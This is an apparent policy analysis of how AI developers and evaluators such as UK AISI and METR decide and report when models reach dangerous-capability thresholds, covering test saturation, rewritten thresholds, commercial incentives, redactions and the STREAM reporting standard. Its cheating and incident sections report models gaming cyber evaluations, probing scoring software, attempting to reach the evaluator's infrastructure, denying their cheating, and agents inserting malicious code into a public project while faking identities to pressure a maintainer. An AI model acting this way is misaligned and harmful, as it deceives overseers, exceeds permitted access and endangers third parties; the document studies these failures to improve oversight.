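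Developers don't always flag a model as dangerous sooner when a test saturates. Stein-Perlman noted that for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did not mention this assessment and reported only that the models were below the test's threshold.

### Cheating and the halt to UK AISI's tests

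When a model cheats on a test, the result can overstate or understate its abilities. If nobody notices the cheating, the evaluator may credit the model with an ability it lacks and announce a danger too early. If the evaluator discards every run that involved cheating, it may miss an ability the model has. Checking each run by hand avoids some of these errors but delays the result.

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat. It counted as cheating any action that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates for the five models, each tested in 475 runs of cyber tests.

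| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thought that how developers train their models mattered more. It used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the scoring software. One model, given a task that was impossible because of a configuration error, ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own infrastructure.

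When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between its lowest and highest estimates equals about 18 months of progress.

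Four days after UK AISI's post on cheating, agents in one of its cyber tests began to target real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

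When UK AISI discovered this on 28 July, it stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, which also made the incident possible. UK AISI now requires a reason for each decision to allow internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

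The halt began ten days before OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, so it may explain part of the 91-day gap between OpenAI's rating and UK AISI's Zero Energy results. UK AISI was also still developing the test. Tighter controls could also delay future tests, or lower scores if models lose tools that a real attacker would have.

### Thresholds that moved

Developers can also change a flag's date by rewriting the threshold. Under the same formula, doubling the ability a threshold requires delays the flag by one doubling time, even if the models and tests stay the same. Actual changes are harder to measure because developers usually replace one written description with another.

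OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite removed the levels below High from its scale. In February, OpenAI had rated deep research Medium for biological and chemical threats, so readers could see that the product was partway to High. In April it could say only that o3 was below High, and it had to use separate forecasts to describe how close its models were. OpenAI had not rated any model High under the old scale, so the rewrite probably had less effect on the date of the first flag than on how easily outsiders could follow models' progress toward High. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, so it could not flag later models for that risk.

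The rewrite also made OpenAI's ratings easier to compare with outside results. A High rating now describes what a model can do without safeguards, whereas the old rule for releases used the score after safeguards. Evaluators that test a model with its safeguards off are therefore measuring something closer to what OpenAI rates.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had a larger effect on the AI research threshold, because it began the move away from the old threshold, which was a model that could replace a junior researcher. A model that could do that job without doubling the pace of progress would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic had already found the old threshold hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. If it had kept that threshold, it might well have had to flag Claude Mythos Preview as a precaution in April, seven months before it declared the new one met. However,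 the new wording can also lead Anthropic to flag a model earlier, because it lets the company count progress that it expects but has not yet seen.

Outside reviewers have to keep up with these changes. METR addressed different questions in its May and November 2026 reviews, so the six months between them do not measure how long METR took to change its mind.

### Incentives on both sides

A High rating can oblige a developer to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release, all of which cost money. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to give a lower rating or postpone the decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also write their safety reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. As a warning from another industry, it cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx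 for five years.

It is hard to tell from a date alone whether this pressure had any effect. METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated the acceleration of its research, when the company was preparing to sell shares in what KSL reported might be the largest offering ever. But Anthropic had invited METR to investigate earlier in the year, which a company would not do if it simply wanted to hide the acceleration. Investors may also welcome fast progress, so the share sale did not clearly give Anthropic a reason to make a low estimate.

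Developers can gain publicity by calling a model dangerous, because the claim also advertises the model's abilities. Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. This motive would lead developers to flag models earlier, but it doesn't explain the largest flags well. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, so both companies gave something up when they acted on their judgments. UK AISI's tests then found large gains in both models. Publicity is a more plausible explanation when a company gives up nothing by making a dramatic announcement and outsiders cannot check it.

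Evaluators depend on access that companies can withdraw. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

METR has described how the need for good relations with companies affected its work. For its early 2026 assessment of four companies, it objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are more likely to soften an evaluator's published findings than to delay them. In the same month, METR (2026) still criticised a company directly, concluding that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

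### What evaluators may publish

Under some of its earlier arrangements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 omitted details of the checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions. METR had given OpenAI the interim report on 1 August, so OpenAI had METR's preliminary view before the public did, which a comparison of publication dates would not show.

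When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what readers were missing. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages the company had removed from the public version. It also received an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research.

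METR's terms for the four-company assessment gave it more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each company could remove or anonymise its own confidential information, and METR noted such changes only if it thought them highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also withdraw before approving the use of its information, without public notice, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, 64 days later.

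METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came out much faster, seven days after the work ended, but included less of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR could describe its level of access, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

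Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers and also considered the material commercially sensitive, according to McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some details, but the company under review decided which ones. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Zvi supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report without making it public.

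### A standard for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy called STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies while developing it. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though they expect others could extend it to areas such as cyberattacks.

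STREAM asks a developer to state:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards active
- how it elicited the model's abilities, and how many times it ran the test
- what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote this down in advance
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

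Answers to these questions would address much of Stein-Perlman's complaint and help readers work out whether two parties disagreed because they had tested different versions of a model, used different methods or demanded different levels of proof. If an answer might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Epoch AI could not tell whether the need for secrecy justified the gaps in Anthropic's account of its Opus 4 trial, and such a statement might have settled the matter.

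STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could describe a weak test perfectly and still miss a dangerous ability. The standard's summary checklist has no item for when the developer ran its tests or made its decision. A report could therefore satisfy every item and still leave outsiders with only a publication date to compare.
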